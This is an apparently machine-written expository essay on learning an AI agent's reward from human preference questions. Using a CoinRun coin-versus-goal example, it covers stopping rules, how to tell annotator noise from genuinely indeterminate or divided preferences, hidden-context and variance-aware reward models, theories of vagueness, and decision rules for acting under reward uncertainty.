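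The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. To interpret the answer, the method gives every feature its own β on every question:

P(A | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β(f) × w(f) × [A(f) − B(f)]))

The sum runs over the features f, where w(f) is the weight of feature f under candidate R, and A(f) and B(f) are the amounts of that feature in the two clips. All the β values are the same unless the robot gives an explanation. In that case, β stays positive for the features the robot named and drops to zero for the others, on the assumption that the person ignores them.

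Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. They ran 20 versions in which the ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of the four relevant features. They scored each learned reward by the true reward of the movements it rated highest. Compared with the standard method, correcting the robot's starting beliefs raised this score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any version was 30.8%, after four questions. When the diagnosis wrongly listed a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot started out worse because it had discarded what it had learned about that feature.

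In the simulations, explanations helped at first, but the score later fell when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. The answers showed how people felt about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others.

The coin question has the same problem. If the agent says "please focus on the coin", β is 2 for the coin and 0 for reaching the right end. A person who wants the coin still picks clip A with probability 0.881, but one who wants the right end chooses at random and picks it half the time. The information gain falls from 0.47 bits to 0.13 bits. If the person ignores the request and weighs both features, the agent also misinterprets the answer.

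Merker and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people in the coffee task. Everyone answered ten questions about each of two neglected features under four conditions, with and without the corrected starting beliefs and with and without explanations. The corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and they helped more together than separately (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and lowered the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But people did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant liked balancing the features, and another was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

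The effects are large for such a small study, but the conditions were favourable. The robot received a correct diagnosis, and its initial teaching came from simulated demonstrators. The researchers also told participants to value keeping the cup upright, close to the table and away from both the laptop and the person. The study therefore shows that explanations help people apply aims they already know, but not whether they help people who are still working out what they want.

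### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also propose a stopping rule. They give each question a penalty, which may reflect the time it takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The agent picks the question with the largest information gain minus penalty, and stops when even the best question's penalty exceeds its information gain.

The table shows the rule applied to questions like the one about clips A and B, assuming β = 2, even starting odds and independent errors. The lead is the number of answers for one candidate minus the number for the other.

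| Lead | Probability of the leading candidate | Information gain from the next question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.21 bits |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.038 bits |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.005 bits |

If each question carries a penalty of 0.1 bits, the agent stops at a lead of two, after an average of 2.5 questions. If the penalty is 0.02 bits, it continues until the lead is three.

The theory doesn't determine how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set the cost so that the rule would stop the agent at about the point where its learning levelled off. They then tested that cost on 100 new simulated users, and the agent stopped close to the best moment. So one cost can suit many similar users, but a designer with real users still has to choose it.

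Bıyık and colleagues call the rule optimal, but their proof covers only sequences of questions fixed in advance. An agent that can react to answers may do better by continuing. Suppose it gives "coin" a probability of 0.95 and each question carries a penalty of 0.12 bits. The next answer would provide only 0.10 bits on average, so the agent stops under the rule. But a "B", which has a probability of 0.16, would lower "coin" to 0.72 and raise the expected gain from a second question to 0.39 bits. Asking once, and a second time only after a "B", gains 0.16 bits on average for an average penalty of 0.14, so the rule stops too early here.

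The opposite failure, in which the agent keeps asking to no effect, matters more for reward disambiguation. Suppose the person's values don't decide between the coin and the right end, and they answer "about equal" every time. Under the threshold model with δ = 1, this answer has a probability of 0.22 under both candidates, so the odds stay even. The agent expects 0.52 bits from the next question, the same as from the last one, and asks again. Five such answers in a row have a probability of about 1 in 1,900 under either candidate, but the agent only compares the candidates with each other, so it never detects that both explain the answers poorly. An agent that discards ties also keeps asking, because it always expects 0.47 bits from the next question.

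A penalty that grows with every similar question would eventually stop the agent from asking more. But the agent would still be at even odds, and nothing would show whether the person was undecided or the penalty had simply become too large.

A person with no preference may pick at random if the form offers only "A" and "B". If the agent stops once it expects to gain less than 0.1 bits from another question, it asks four questions on average before one candidate happens to lead by two answers. It ends up 98% sure that the person wants the coin, or just as sure that they want the right end. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 bits makes this worse. The agent then asks nine questions on average and ends up 99.8% sure. It cannot conclude that the person has no preference, because neither of its two candidates represents that possibility.

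## Telling error from a question with no settled answer

Suppose twenty people each answer the coin question once, and ten pick clip A and ten clip B. With β = 2, every "B" cancels an "A", so the odds between "coin" and "right end" return to even, and the agent asks a twenty-first person.

Neither candidate explains the split. If all twenty people wanted the coin and each picked the better clip 88.1% of the time, exactly ten would make a mistake in about one survey out of 33,000. The same is true if they all wanted the right end.

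### A third hypothesis

The agent can only notice this if it has another explanation to compare with the two candidates. One is that the case is indeterminate: what people value does not settle which candidate is right, so each person is equally likely to pick either clip. A particular series of ten "A" and ten "B" answers then has a probability of 0.5²⁰. Under either candidate it has a probability of (0.881 × 0.119)¹⁰. The ratio is

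[0.25 / (0.881 × 0.119)]¹⁰ ≈ 5,900

An agent that had given the indeterminate case a probability of 1% would now give it 98%. Less even splits are weaker evidence. In this table the two candidates start out equally likely.

| Split among 20 people | Odds for "indeterminate" against the two candidates together |
|---|---|
| 10–10 | 5,900 to 1 for |
| 12–8 | 210 to 1 for |
| 14–6 | 3.9 to 1 for |
| 15–5 | 1.9 to 1 against |
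| 18–2 | 760 to 1 against |

The last row depends heavily on the assumption that people split evenly when nothing settles the question, and they may not. In the kidney study, 54 of 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, even though most of the other group preferred to flip a coin. A looser version of the hypothesis treats every share of "A" answers from 0% to 100% as equally likely. A 10–10 split still favors this version over the candidates by about 1,600 to 1, but an 18–2 split favors the candidates by only 2.9 to 1. A lopsided vote is therefore much weaker evidence of a settled question than the table suggests.

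### Ruling out careless answers

The figure of 5,900 also depends on β. With β = 0.2, people who want the coin pick clip A only 55% of the time, so a 10–10 split is nearly as likely as it would be if they chose at random. The odds that the question is "indeterminate" rather than that people want the coin but answer carelessly are then only 1.1 to 1.

Control questions can separate these explanations. Suppose each of the twenty people also compares two clips, one ending with a coin at the right-hand end and the other ending in a pit, and 18 answer correctly.

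| Explanation | Chance of a 10–10 split | Chance of exactly 18 correct controls | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same goal, β = 2 | 0.00003 | 0.27 | 0.000008 |
| Everyone has the same goal, β = 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.0008 | 0.00013 |
| Indeterminate, β = 2 on the controls | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.048 |

The odds now favor the indeterminate case over general carelessness by about 370 to 1. But a fall into a pit is easy to see, so the agent also needs a control that is as hard to see as a character touching a coin.

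*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) sorts labelling tasks by how much the answer depends on who is labelling. Tasks with an observable answer, such as counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, are at one end. Disagreement on these is noise, which Kraus and Kroll define as unwanted variation that hides the true label. Tasks that guidelines can define well but that remain somewhat ambiguous, such as saying what an unclear image shows, are in the middle. Tasks that draw on people's own beliefs and experience, such as identifying sexist language, are at the other end, and there Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement as a signal worth keeping. They add that subjective tasks also contain noise, from tired annotators or unclear instructions.

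The agent can ask questions from both ends of this scale about the same two clips. It can ask "Did the character touch the coin in clip A?", which has an observable answer, and then "Which clip comes closer to what the player should do?", which doesn't. If 18 of 20 people get the first question right and the group then splits 10–10 on the second, bad eyesight and blurred clips are unlikely to explain the split.

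### Asking everyone twice

An even split can still have two explanations. Each person may have no view and pick at random, or ten people may want the coin and ten the right end, and each would give the same answer tomorrow. If the agent knows nothing about who is answering, every answer has a probability of one half under both explanations, so a single round of answers cannot distinguish them, however many people take part.

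A second round can. Someone who picks at random gives the same answer twice 50% of the time. Someone with a fixed goal and β = 2 gives the same answer twice with probability

0.881² + 0.119² = 0.79

If 16 of the 20 people repeat their answer, the odds are 47 to 1 in favor of two stable camps over random choice. If only 10 do, the odds are 60 to 1 in favor of random choice. If 13 do, the odds are about even, but 13 is also roughly the number the agent should expect if half the people have firm goals and half are guessing. A third and fourth round would then show who has firm goals and who is guessing.

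*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a general version of this comparison. Count "A" as +1 and "B" as −1, and let τ be the variance between people in their average answers, which measures how far they differ persistently. Then

[chance that two different people disagree] − [chance that one person disagrees with themselves] = τ / 2

For the two camps, the average answers are about +0.76 and −0.76, so τ is 0.58. Two different people disagree 50% of the time and one person disagrees with themselves 21% of the time, a gap of 0.29. The gap is zero if people choose at random, because both rates are 50%, and also if everyone wants the coin and makes independent mistakes, because both rates are 21%. So the gap measures lasting differences between people and is not affected by errors that all of them are equally prone to.

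People who remember their first answer can spoil this test. If 58% of the random choosers repeat their first answer from memory, 79% of the second answers will match the first, the same rate as with two camps. The agent can wait longer before the second round, swap the clips' positions on the screen, or use new clips that raise the same issue. It can also estimate the effect of memory by asking twice about two clips that people have no reason to rank, such as two equally good routes to a coin at the right-hand end. If 60% of those answers match, about 20% of people are probably repeating their first answer from memory. The agent should then expect about 60% of answers to match with random choosers and about 83% with two camps.

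How consistent someone looks also depends on how fine the answer scale is. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), an annotator who had sorted environmental images by visibility in May labelled 232 of them again in August and changed 54% of the exact labels. Of the 161 images that got a visibility class both times, 94% moved by at most one class, and 89% kept the same broad grouping of "good" or "poor". This is one person on one task, but it shows how someone with a stable view can look erratic on a fine scale. For the coin question, asking "A or B?" is a better retest than asking for a score out of 100.

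This table brings the tests together:

| Control questions | First answers about A and B | Same people asked again | Likely diagnosis | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many wrong | Split | About half match | General carelessness or confusion | Fix the task before using any answers |
| Mostly right | Large majority | Most match | One shared goal | Look for a bias everyone shares |
| Mostly right | Split | About half match | No view, or the clips are too hard to judge | Ask what happened in each clip |
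| Mostly right | Split | About 79% match | Two camps | Ask how each camp understood the question |
| Mostly right | Majority changes with the wording | Match only if the wording stays the same | The question is producing the answer | Use both wordings equally often |
| Mostly right | Many "can't rank them" | Most match | A tie, or options people cannot compare | Use the small-improvement test |

When people split into two stable camps, each person still has a definite answer. The open question is whose answer the agent should follow, or whether some fact outside both camps, such as what the designers intended, decides the case. The third row comes closest to a case that nothing settles, provided that people can see the clips and understand the question.

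### What hidden context does to a learned reward

Most reward learning skips these checks and puts everyone's answers into one dataset. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses the effects of doing this. It defines hidden context as anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the learner's input, such as who is answering, the day of the week, the goal someone has in mind or random errors in their judgement.

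Their main theorem concerns the standard method, which fits one reward per option using the Boltzmann formula. With unlimited answers about randomly chosen pairs, this method ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. This ranking can differ from one based on average reward. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for poorer students. The method therefore ranks answers that leave out the grants higher, even though the minority who need the grants need them badly.

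Borda count can also make the ranking of two clips depend on a third. Suppose 9 of 20 people want the coin and 11 want the right end, and nobody makes mistakes. With only clips A and B, B wins by 55% to 45%. Suppose a third clip, A−, is then added, in which the character takes the coin two seconds later than in A. The coin camp ranks the clips A, A−, B, and the other camp ranks them B, A, A−. 45% of people prefer A to B and everyone prefers A to A−, so A's average is 72.5%. B's average is 55%, because 55% of people prefer it to each of the other clips. The standard method now ranks A first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

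Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone. They show that the learned ranking does match the ranking by average reward under ordinary noise, where the hidden part of the reward varies independently and in the same way for every option, and its distribution is not odd. The two rankings can differ when hidden context affects some options more than others, as the grants do.

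Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. One version learns a mean and a variance for each option, and another learns a probability for each of several fixed reward levels. Both versions give r², the share of the variation in reward that the observed options explain. A low r² means much of the variation comes from something hidden.

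They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot replies in which people judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but 0.53 when the researchers combined the halves without labelling which standard applied. With the other version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so both versions detected a conflict that the researchers knew was there.

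However, a low r² does not show what the hidden context is, because hidden context is defined to include random errors as well as differences in goals. Twenty people who guess can produce the same anonymous answers about clips A and B as twenty people who are firmly divided. A model that learns only from those answers cannot tell the groups apart, no matter how flexible its distributions are.

### Why annotators disagree

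Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the causes of real disagreements between annotators. They used two datasets of chatbot replies that keep each annotator's answer: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

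They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, several of which could apply to one pair. Differences in length were the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Requests open to more than one reading contributed to 20% and 22%. For example, when a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, the chatbot described itself as a server in one reply and imitated a server's command prompt in the other. Factual errors and other faults in the replies contributed to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes, not annotator error.

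The overall rate of disagreement is poor evidence for that conclusion. If four people each pick the better reply 88.1% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them will disagree with the rest on 40% of pairs, which is almost exactly the MultiPref figure. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues left out the mildest cases. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

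The sorting also has a weakness, because none of its ten categories is for simple annotator mistakes, and someone who reads two different replies looking for a reason for disagreement will usually find one. When three of the researchers independently labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their analysis shows that most of these pairs had good reasons for disagreement, but only a second round of answers could show how often those reasons caused it.

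Such a second round is rarely possible with existing data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of variation in human labels, notes that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge everyone's answers into one consensus label. Neither kind shows where annotators disagree.

When the data show who gave each label, researchers can use statistical models to look for persistent differences between annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the variation in labels into the difficulty of each item, each annotator's own tendencies, and patterns of agreement between particular annotators. In its case study, stable tendencies and consistent patterns of agreement accounted for more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did. This is direct evidence that disagreement can persist, but it comes from one dataset, and an annotator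 with a persistent tendency may still be repeating the same misreading.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds instead. Its Bayesian model is meant to remove careless answers while keeping disagreements between groups. On synthetic data with known groups, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of merging answers. This would help with the coin question if, say, experienced players wanted coins and beginners wanted to finish levels. If players' preferences were unrelated to any recorded group, the model couldn't use backgrounds to separate the two camps.

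### Reward models that store a spread

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well reward models can identify pairs on which people strongly disagree. They trained standard Boltzmann models and models with a mean and a variance. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a random pair of this kind as more divisive than a random pair on which people agree, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Picks the preferred reply, MultiPref | Detects divergence, MultiPref | Detects divergence, HelpSteer2 |
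|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, trained on majority answers | 66.3% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Boltzmann, trained on every answer | 64.8% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The single-number models are no better than guessing at finding divisive pairs, even when they learn from every annotator's answer. Models that also store a variance do better without losing accuracy, but their score of 0.62 is still modest. Language models acting as judges also fail to recognize divisive pairs. On MultiPref, one such judge named a winner in 73.8% of divisive pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed.

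Variances bring a difficulty of their own. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that choices alone cannot determine them. In the usual model, each reply's reward follows a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ([r(A) − r(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²])

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this unchanged. A gap of 1 with standard deviations of 1 predicts that 76% of people prefer A, and so does a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 2. It is the same problem as with β and the reward scale, except that now each option has its own noise level.

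Their solution is to ask about each option separately as well as in pairs. Fix two thresholds, such as 0.4 for "acceptable" and 0.8 for "good", and record how often an option passes each. Suppose 84% of people call clip A at least acceptable and 50% call it good. On a standard bell curve these shares correspond to z-values of 1 and 0, so

s(A) = (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0) = 0.4

r(A) = 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8

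Zhang and colleagues' model gets some of the same help from its training data, which record ties and distinguish slight from significant preferences. An earlier version that used only the winner of each pair did worse, picking the preferred reply in MultiPref 53.3% of the time.

Fang and colleagues took the extra labels from existing reward models and language-model judges because the datasets lacked them. With labels from one such judge, a model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on the RewardBench test, compared with 71.7% for a standard model. On a second test, PPE-P, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the standard model's 59.3%. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from the judge's knowledge of good replies rather than better estimates of variance. The variances also depend partly on the judge, so they do not yet measure how much people disagree. With labels from people, the method could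 measure that disagreement, but it would still mix it with each person's own inconsistency.

A bell curve also has only one peak, so it represents two opposing camps poorly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each reply a probability for every whole-number rating from 1 to 9, so a reply that half of people love and half dislike could have peaks at 8 and 2. The paper says that this lets the model capture disagreement between annotators, but it also treats a wide distribution as a sign that the model lacks confidence. The shape alone doesn't show which of the two is present. The main experiments test accuracy and calibration, and do not check the distributions against real splits of opinion. They also compare replies by the average of each distribution, so the reply with peaks at 8 and 2 gets the same 5 as one that everybody finds mediocre.

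### When people split over a question that has an answer

All of these methods detect disagreement or instability, which can also occur when a question has a settled answer. If twenty people without a calculator were asked whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, they would disagree, though they would do well on easier sums. They might well change their answers a week later if they had forgotten the first ones. This pattern matches the third row of the table of diagnoses, but the question has a settled answer. The number is not prime, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

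Stable camps can also form around questions that have a correct answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Many people insist that switching makes no difference, while others insist that it doubles the chance of winning. Both groups would pass simple control questions about probability and give the same answers if asked again. The second group is right, because the first choice wins only one time in three.

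The agent can often expose such cases by giving people the information they lack. It can show the factors of the number, or play the game show a thousand times with and without switching. If people who disagreed then converge, the question probably had an answer. For the coin question, the agent could show the whole level, explain what happens after each clip ends, and ask again.

Persuasion can also make people's answers converge. To check for this, the agent can divide people into groups, give each group the same facts in a different order, and compare their final answers. If every group chooses the coin, the facts probably produced the agreement. If the groups that hear about coins first choose the coin and the others choose the right end, the order produced the agreement within each group.

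Sometimes a question needs to be split because it has more than one meaning. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963. People who give different years may agree on all the historical facts and only disagree about which event the question means. Each reading has a settled answer, so another vote on the original wording would not help.

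The study behind that example asked 20 Malaysians to judge three chatbot replies to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt, and let them accept as many replies as they liked. In 79% of prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more people. Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner discards valid answers. But people accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting that share at random would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of prompts. The result shows that people often accept more than one answer when the form allows it. It doesn't show that those prompts divide people by culture, and two acceptable replies may still differ in quality.

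CoinRun testers may also be answering different questions. Some may say how they would like to play, and others what they think the programmers intended, so the agent has to specify which question it is asking. "What did the programmers want?" may have an answer that no tester knows.

### When people agree without a settled answer

Agreement can mislead just as easily. Kraus and Kroll recall a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers got their coders to agree by writing detailed rules, but the rules replaced viewers' idea of violence with a simpler one. As a result, *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

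*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) found a similar effect in language models. Four models classified rules by whether a fixed check could settle them or they needed judgement. "Logs are retained for twenty-four months" needs only a check, while "the disclosure is adequate" needs judgement. When all four models agreed that a check was enough, they were right 99% of the time on synthetic rules and 97% on regulatory text. On the rules of a deployed AI agent, they were right only 83% of the time, because all four tended to make the same mistake. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make their shared answers more accurate. Another language model supplied the correct answers for the real rules, so these percentages are approximate. People may also share fewer errors than models do.

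An agent that suspects such a bias could reword the coin question without changing its meaning, as Rhodes did with the rules in his rewording test. Claude Opus changed its label on 33% of borderline rules but only 5% of control rules, and GPT-4o changed its label on 44% and 7%. The control results show that rewording alone rarely changed an answer that was clear to begin with. This test would still miss a bias that every wording triggers.

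Twenty matching answers about clips A and B are good evidence of a shared goal only if the agent has some reason to think people could have answered differently. If the clip of the coin is also brighter and shorter, everyone may be choosing it for those reasons. The agent can check by changing one suspected feature at a time and seeing whether the majority's choice changes.

### Is there a fact that nobody can find?

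People may still disagree or waver after they have seen the clips clearly, passed every control and heard all the relevant facts. One explanation is that the question has no correct answer. Another is that it has one nobody can know, as in the epistemic view that the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends in *Vagueness* (1994). On this view, even a vague word such as "heap" has a sharp boundary. Some exact number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, but nobody can know which number it is.

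Part of Williamson's case for a hidden boundary between heaps and non-heaps is logical. Suppose that "this is a heap" is neither true nor false. By the ordinary rules of truth, the sentence is true if the thing is a heap and false if it is not. So if the sentence isn't true, the thing is not a heap, and if it isn't false, the thing is not a non-heap. These conclusions contradict each other. Williamson prefers to keep the ordinary rules and accept a hidden boundary.

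He also explains why the boundary stays unknown. People's use of a word fixes its meaning, and a slightly different pattern of use would have put the boundary somewhere else without anyone noticing. Someone who guessed the right number of grains would therefore be right by luck and wouldn't know where the boundary is.

Rival views deny that there is a boundary to find. Kit Fine's 1975 paper *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* develops one of them, supervaluationism. A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and a sentence is true only if it is true under all of them. A borderline sentence is true under some and false under others, so it is neither true nor false. To escape Williamson's contradiction, a supervaluationist has to reject his assumption that "this is a heap" is true if and only if this is a heap. Critics find that hard to accept, while many others find it harder to believe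 that one grain separates a heap from a non-heap.

Lawyers have a similar dispute, which Buyl and colleagues compare with the latitude companies give annotators. H. L. A. Hart held that legal rules do not settle some cases, so judges have to use their discretion. Ronald Dworkin replied that broader principles usually still determine a right answer, even when competent lawyers disagree about what it is. Judges publish reasons and follow precedents, which lets others examine how they used their discretion, but an annotator's click leaves no such record.

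The tests above can separate borderline cases from ordinary mistakes, but they can't decide between Williamson's and Fine's explanations of borderline cases. Both philosophers expect people to waver over such cases, and neither expects more facts or more time to help. If people converge after learning a missing fact, that counts against both explanations, since it suggests ignorance that could be cured. Continued disagreement raises the probability of both without favoring either. A better account of how use fixes meaning, or a better logic for borderline sentences, might lead a philosopher to change sides, but another person choosing clip A probably would not.

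The agent can handle some reward questions without resolving this dispute. If the people who set the task never had a view about coins in the middle of a level, and nothing else they value decides the matter, then "they wanted the coin" and "they wanted the right end" are both false. Fine can accept this, and so can Williamson, since a sharp boundary between heaps and non-heaps doesn't imply that people have a preference about every pair of clips.

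## Acting when the answers leave the reward unsettled

An agent that has finished asking questions still has to play the level. It may give "coin" and "right end" a probability of 0.5 each because it has heard too few answers, or because the tests for telling error from an unsettled question suggest the case is indeterminate. Its next action should depend on which reason applies.

### Two kinds of even odds

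Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, illustrates the difference with a voter who may have promised at a party to support Mary and has since learned that Fred has better policies. In one version, the voter can't remember what they said. In another, they remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and they were fairly drunk, so it is a borderline case of promising. Asking other guests could help the voter who forgot, but not the one who remembers, because that voter already knows everything relevant. Williams says that gathering evidence seems out of place when one knows there is no fact to find.

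Suppose a level in the coin example leaves time for only one goal, and the right one is worth one point. An agent that doesn't know which goal is right and picks at random expects 0.5 points. If it first asks a person with β = 2 and follows the answer, it picks the right goal 88.1% of the time, so the answer adds 0.38 expected points on every level where it applies. If the case is indeterminate, the person answers at random, and following the answer brings the agent no closer to anything people want.

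Uncertainty about the reward is also a reason to avoid irreversible steps. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) recommends that an agent unsure of its reward keep the ability to pursue any of the candidate rewards later, when it will know more. If touching the coin ended the level, an agent still waiting for an answer should stay away from it, but waiting has no such benefit when no answer is coming.

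If Williamson is right that borderline cases have answers nobody can know, the 0.5 is an ordinary probability in both cases, but that gives the agent no more reason to keep asking. His view mainly affects whether the agent may average over the candidates as it would over possible facts. Williams is inclined to think it may if Williamson is right, but knows of no compelling argument either way.

### Mixing the candidates

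Armstrong considers cases where people could extend a value in several ways and their choice depends on how someone presents the problem. He suggests they might accept that several extensions are possible. The agent would then use a conservative mix of them all and expect to learn nothing more. One mix he proposes is the sum of the logarithms of the rewards.

To see how this differs from maximising expected reward, suppose the agent will play 100 levels, each with time for either the coin or the right end. If it goes for the coin in n levels, "coin" gives it n points and "right end" gives it 100 − n. The weights are 0.6 for "coin" and 0.4 for "right end". Expected reward is

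0.6 × n + 0.4 × (100 − n) = 40 + 0.2 × n

which is highest at n = 100, so the agent never heads for the right end. The conservative mix is

log(n) + log(100 − n) = log[n × (100 − n)]

which is highest at n = 50. Multiplying each logarithm by its candidate's weight gives 60 levels to the coin and 40 to the right end.

If the agent has time in the levels to take the coin and then run to the right end, it can score 100 under both candidate rewards. All these rules select that path, so the agent should look for such a path before deciding how to divide its effort.

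*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that when a robot maximises expected reward, a slight difference in probability between two rewards can determine everything it does. In the paper's example, the robot earns one point per turn on a left-hand square under one reward and on a right-hand square under the other. If it gives the first reward a probability of 50.1%, it should go left and stay there forever. Armstrong points out that someone who favoured the right-hand square would have accepted this rule before knowing which reward would be more probable, even though the result seems unfair to them. An even chance of all the turns is worth as much on average as half of them, and alternating wastes turns on moving between the squares.

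He argues for a mixture because, in his view, human values usually have diminishing returns. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. When he gives the robot's rewards even mildly diminishing returns and makes later turns count slightly less, the robot's best policy is to keep going back to both squares. In the AXRP interview, he says that the value of the *Mona Lisa* in human lives is undefined for people who haven't worked it out, but that most of their possible answers would not lead to a world without art or one without people.

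Whether this applies to CoinRun depends on what the coins are for. If the hundredth coin is worth as much as the first, an even split scores 50 points under either candidate reward, while going only for coins scores 60 on average. An agent that splits evenly therefore gives up an average of ten points to avoid scoring nothing if the reward is "right end".

That loss is hard to justify while the agent can still learn which goal is right. In Armstrong's CoinRun test, the agent that averaged the two hypotheses did worse than the one that used the human's answer. Armstrong's article assumes that the robot can't learn anything more about its reward. Rohin Shah comments that if it can, optimising the most likely or the expected reward is almost always worse. Armstrong agrees that treating a learning process as finished causes problems.

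### Other rules and what they cost

A cautious agent could act only where all the surviving candidate rewards agree. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explores a version of this rule for detecting incomparable options. The agent contains several reward models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently, and it prefers one option to another only if every model ranks that option higher. As in Aumann's model of incomplete preferences, the models may still rank the options differently after a small improvement to one of them, so the agent responds to the small-improvement test as a person would who found the options incomparable.

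The ensemble can only reproduce the range of weights its designer gave it. The same models could also represent an agent that knows the coin has one correct value but hasn't found out which. Wang separates the two cases by what the designer assumes. A designer who uses robust optimisation, a standard method for uncertain weights, assumes that a correct set of weights exists, while one who uses the ensemble does not. The agent can't tell from the models' disagreement alone which assumption is right, so it also needs the earlier tests.

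Requiring unanimity can also leave the agent doing nothing. In all 100 levels, the agent should avoid pits under both "coin" and "right end", but the two rewards put its goal in different places. Standing still scores zero under both, and splitting evenly between the two goals would score higher under either. The rule therefore makes sense mainly when acting could do serious harm under one of the candidate rewards, or when the agent has time to wait.

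Decision theorists have a weaker rule for incomplete rankings, which removes only options that are worse than some alternative on every permitted view. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) attributes a version of it to Amartya Sen, who noted that people sometimes have to act before they have ranked everything, and can then choose an option that is not known to be worse than any other. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) describes a similar rule for sets of probabilities and notes that it may keep every option. Here, the rule excludes standing still but keeps every division of the 100 levels if the weight on "coin" could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, because no division beats another across that whole range.

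Maximising the worst case always produces a recommendation, and in this example it gives 50 levels to each goal. Armstrong criticises the rule in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. Suppose that only one of a huge number of features is essential and the agent doesn't know which. An agent that maximises the worst case has to protect every feature as if it were essential. If one has already failed, the agent will give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of repairing that feature. Armstrong argues that an agent can include any good reason for caution in a weighted mixture as an explicit penalty, and then compare it with other losses.

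He admits that he hasn't fully proved this, and the argument works only for dangers that the designer has thought of. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* disputes his broader claim that uncertainty over rewards defeats Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. Its author also withdraws their own earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats one form of the problem.

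When people fall into stable camps, the agent may not have to compromise. If each person plays separately, it can collect coins for one camp and go to the right end of the level for the other. If everyone shares the same 100 levels, and 12 people want coins while 8 want the right end, a proportional split would give 60 levels to the first camp and 40 to the second. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of each person's reward gives the same split. But if the smaller camp misread the question, the agent will play 40 levels for the wrong goal.

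A chatbot can sometimes keep several answers instead of dividing its effort. In Chua and colleagues' study of Malaysian users, the third of three replies won on only 14 of 107 prompts, although at least two of the three judges accepted it on 73. Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers broke ties, since the first reply won most often, on 57 prompts, even though people accepted the second more often overall. Still, a rule that keeps only the winner can discard many replies that most judges accept.

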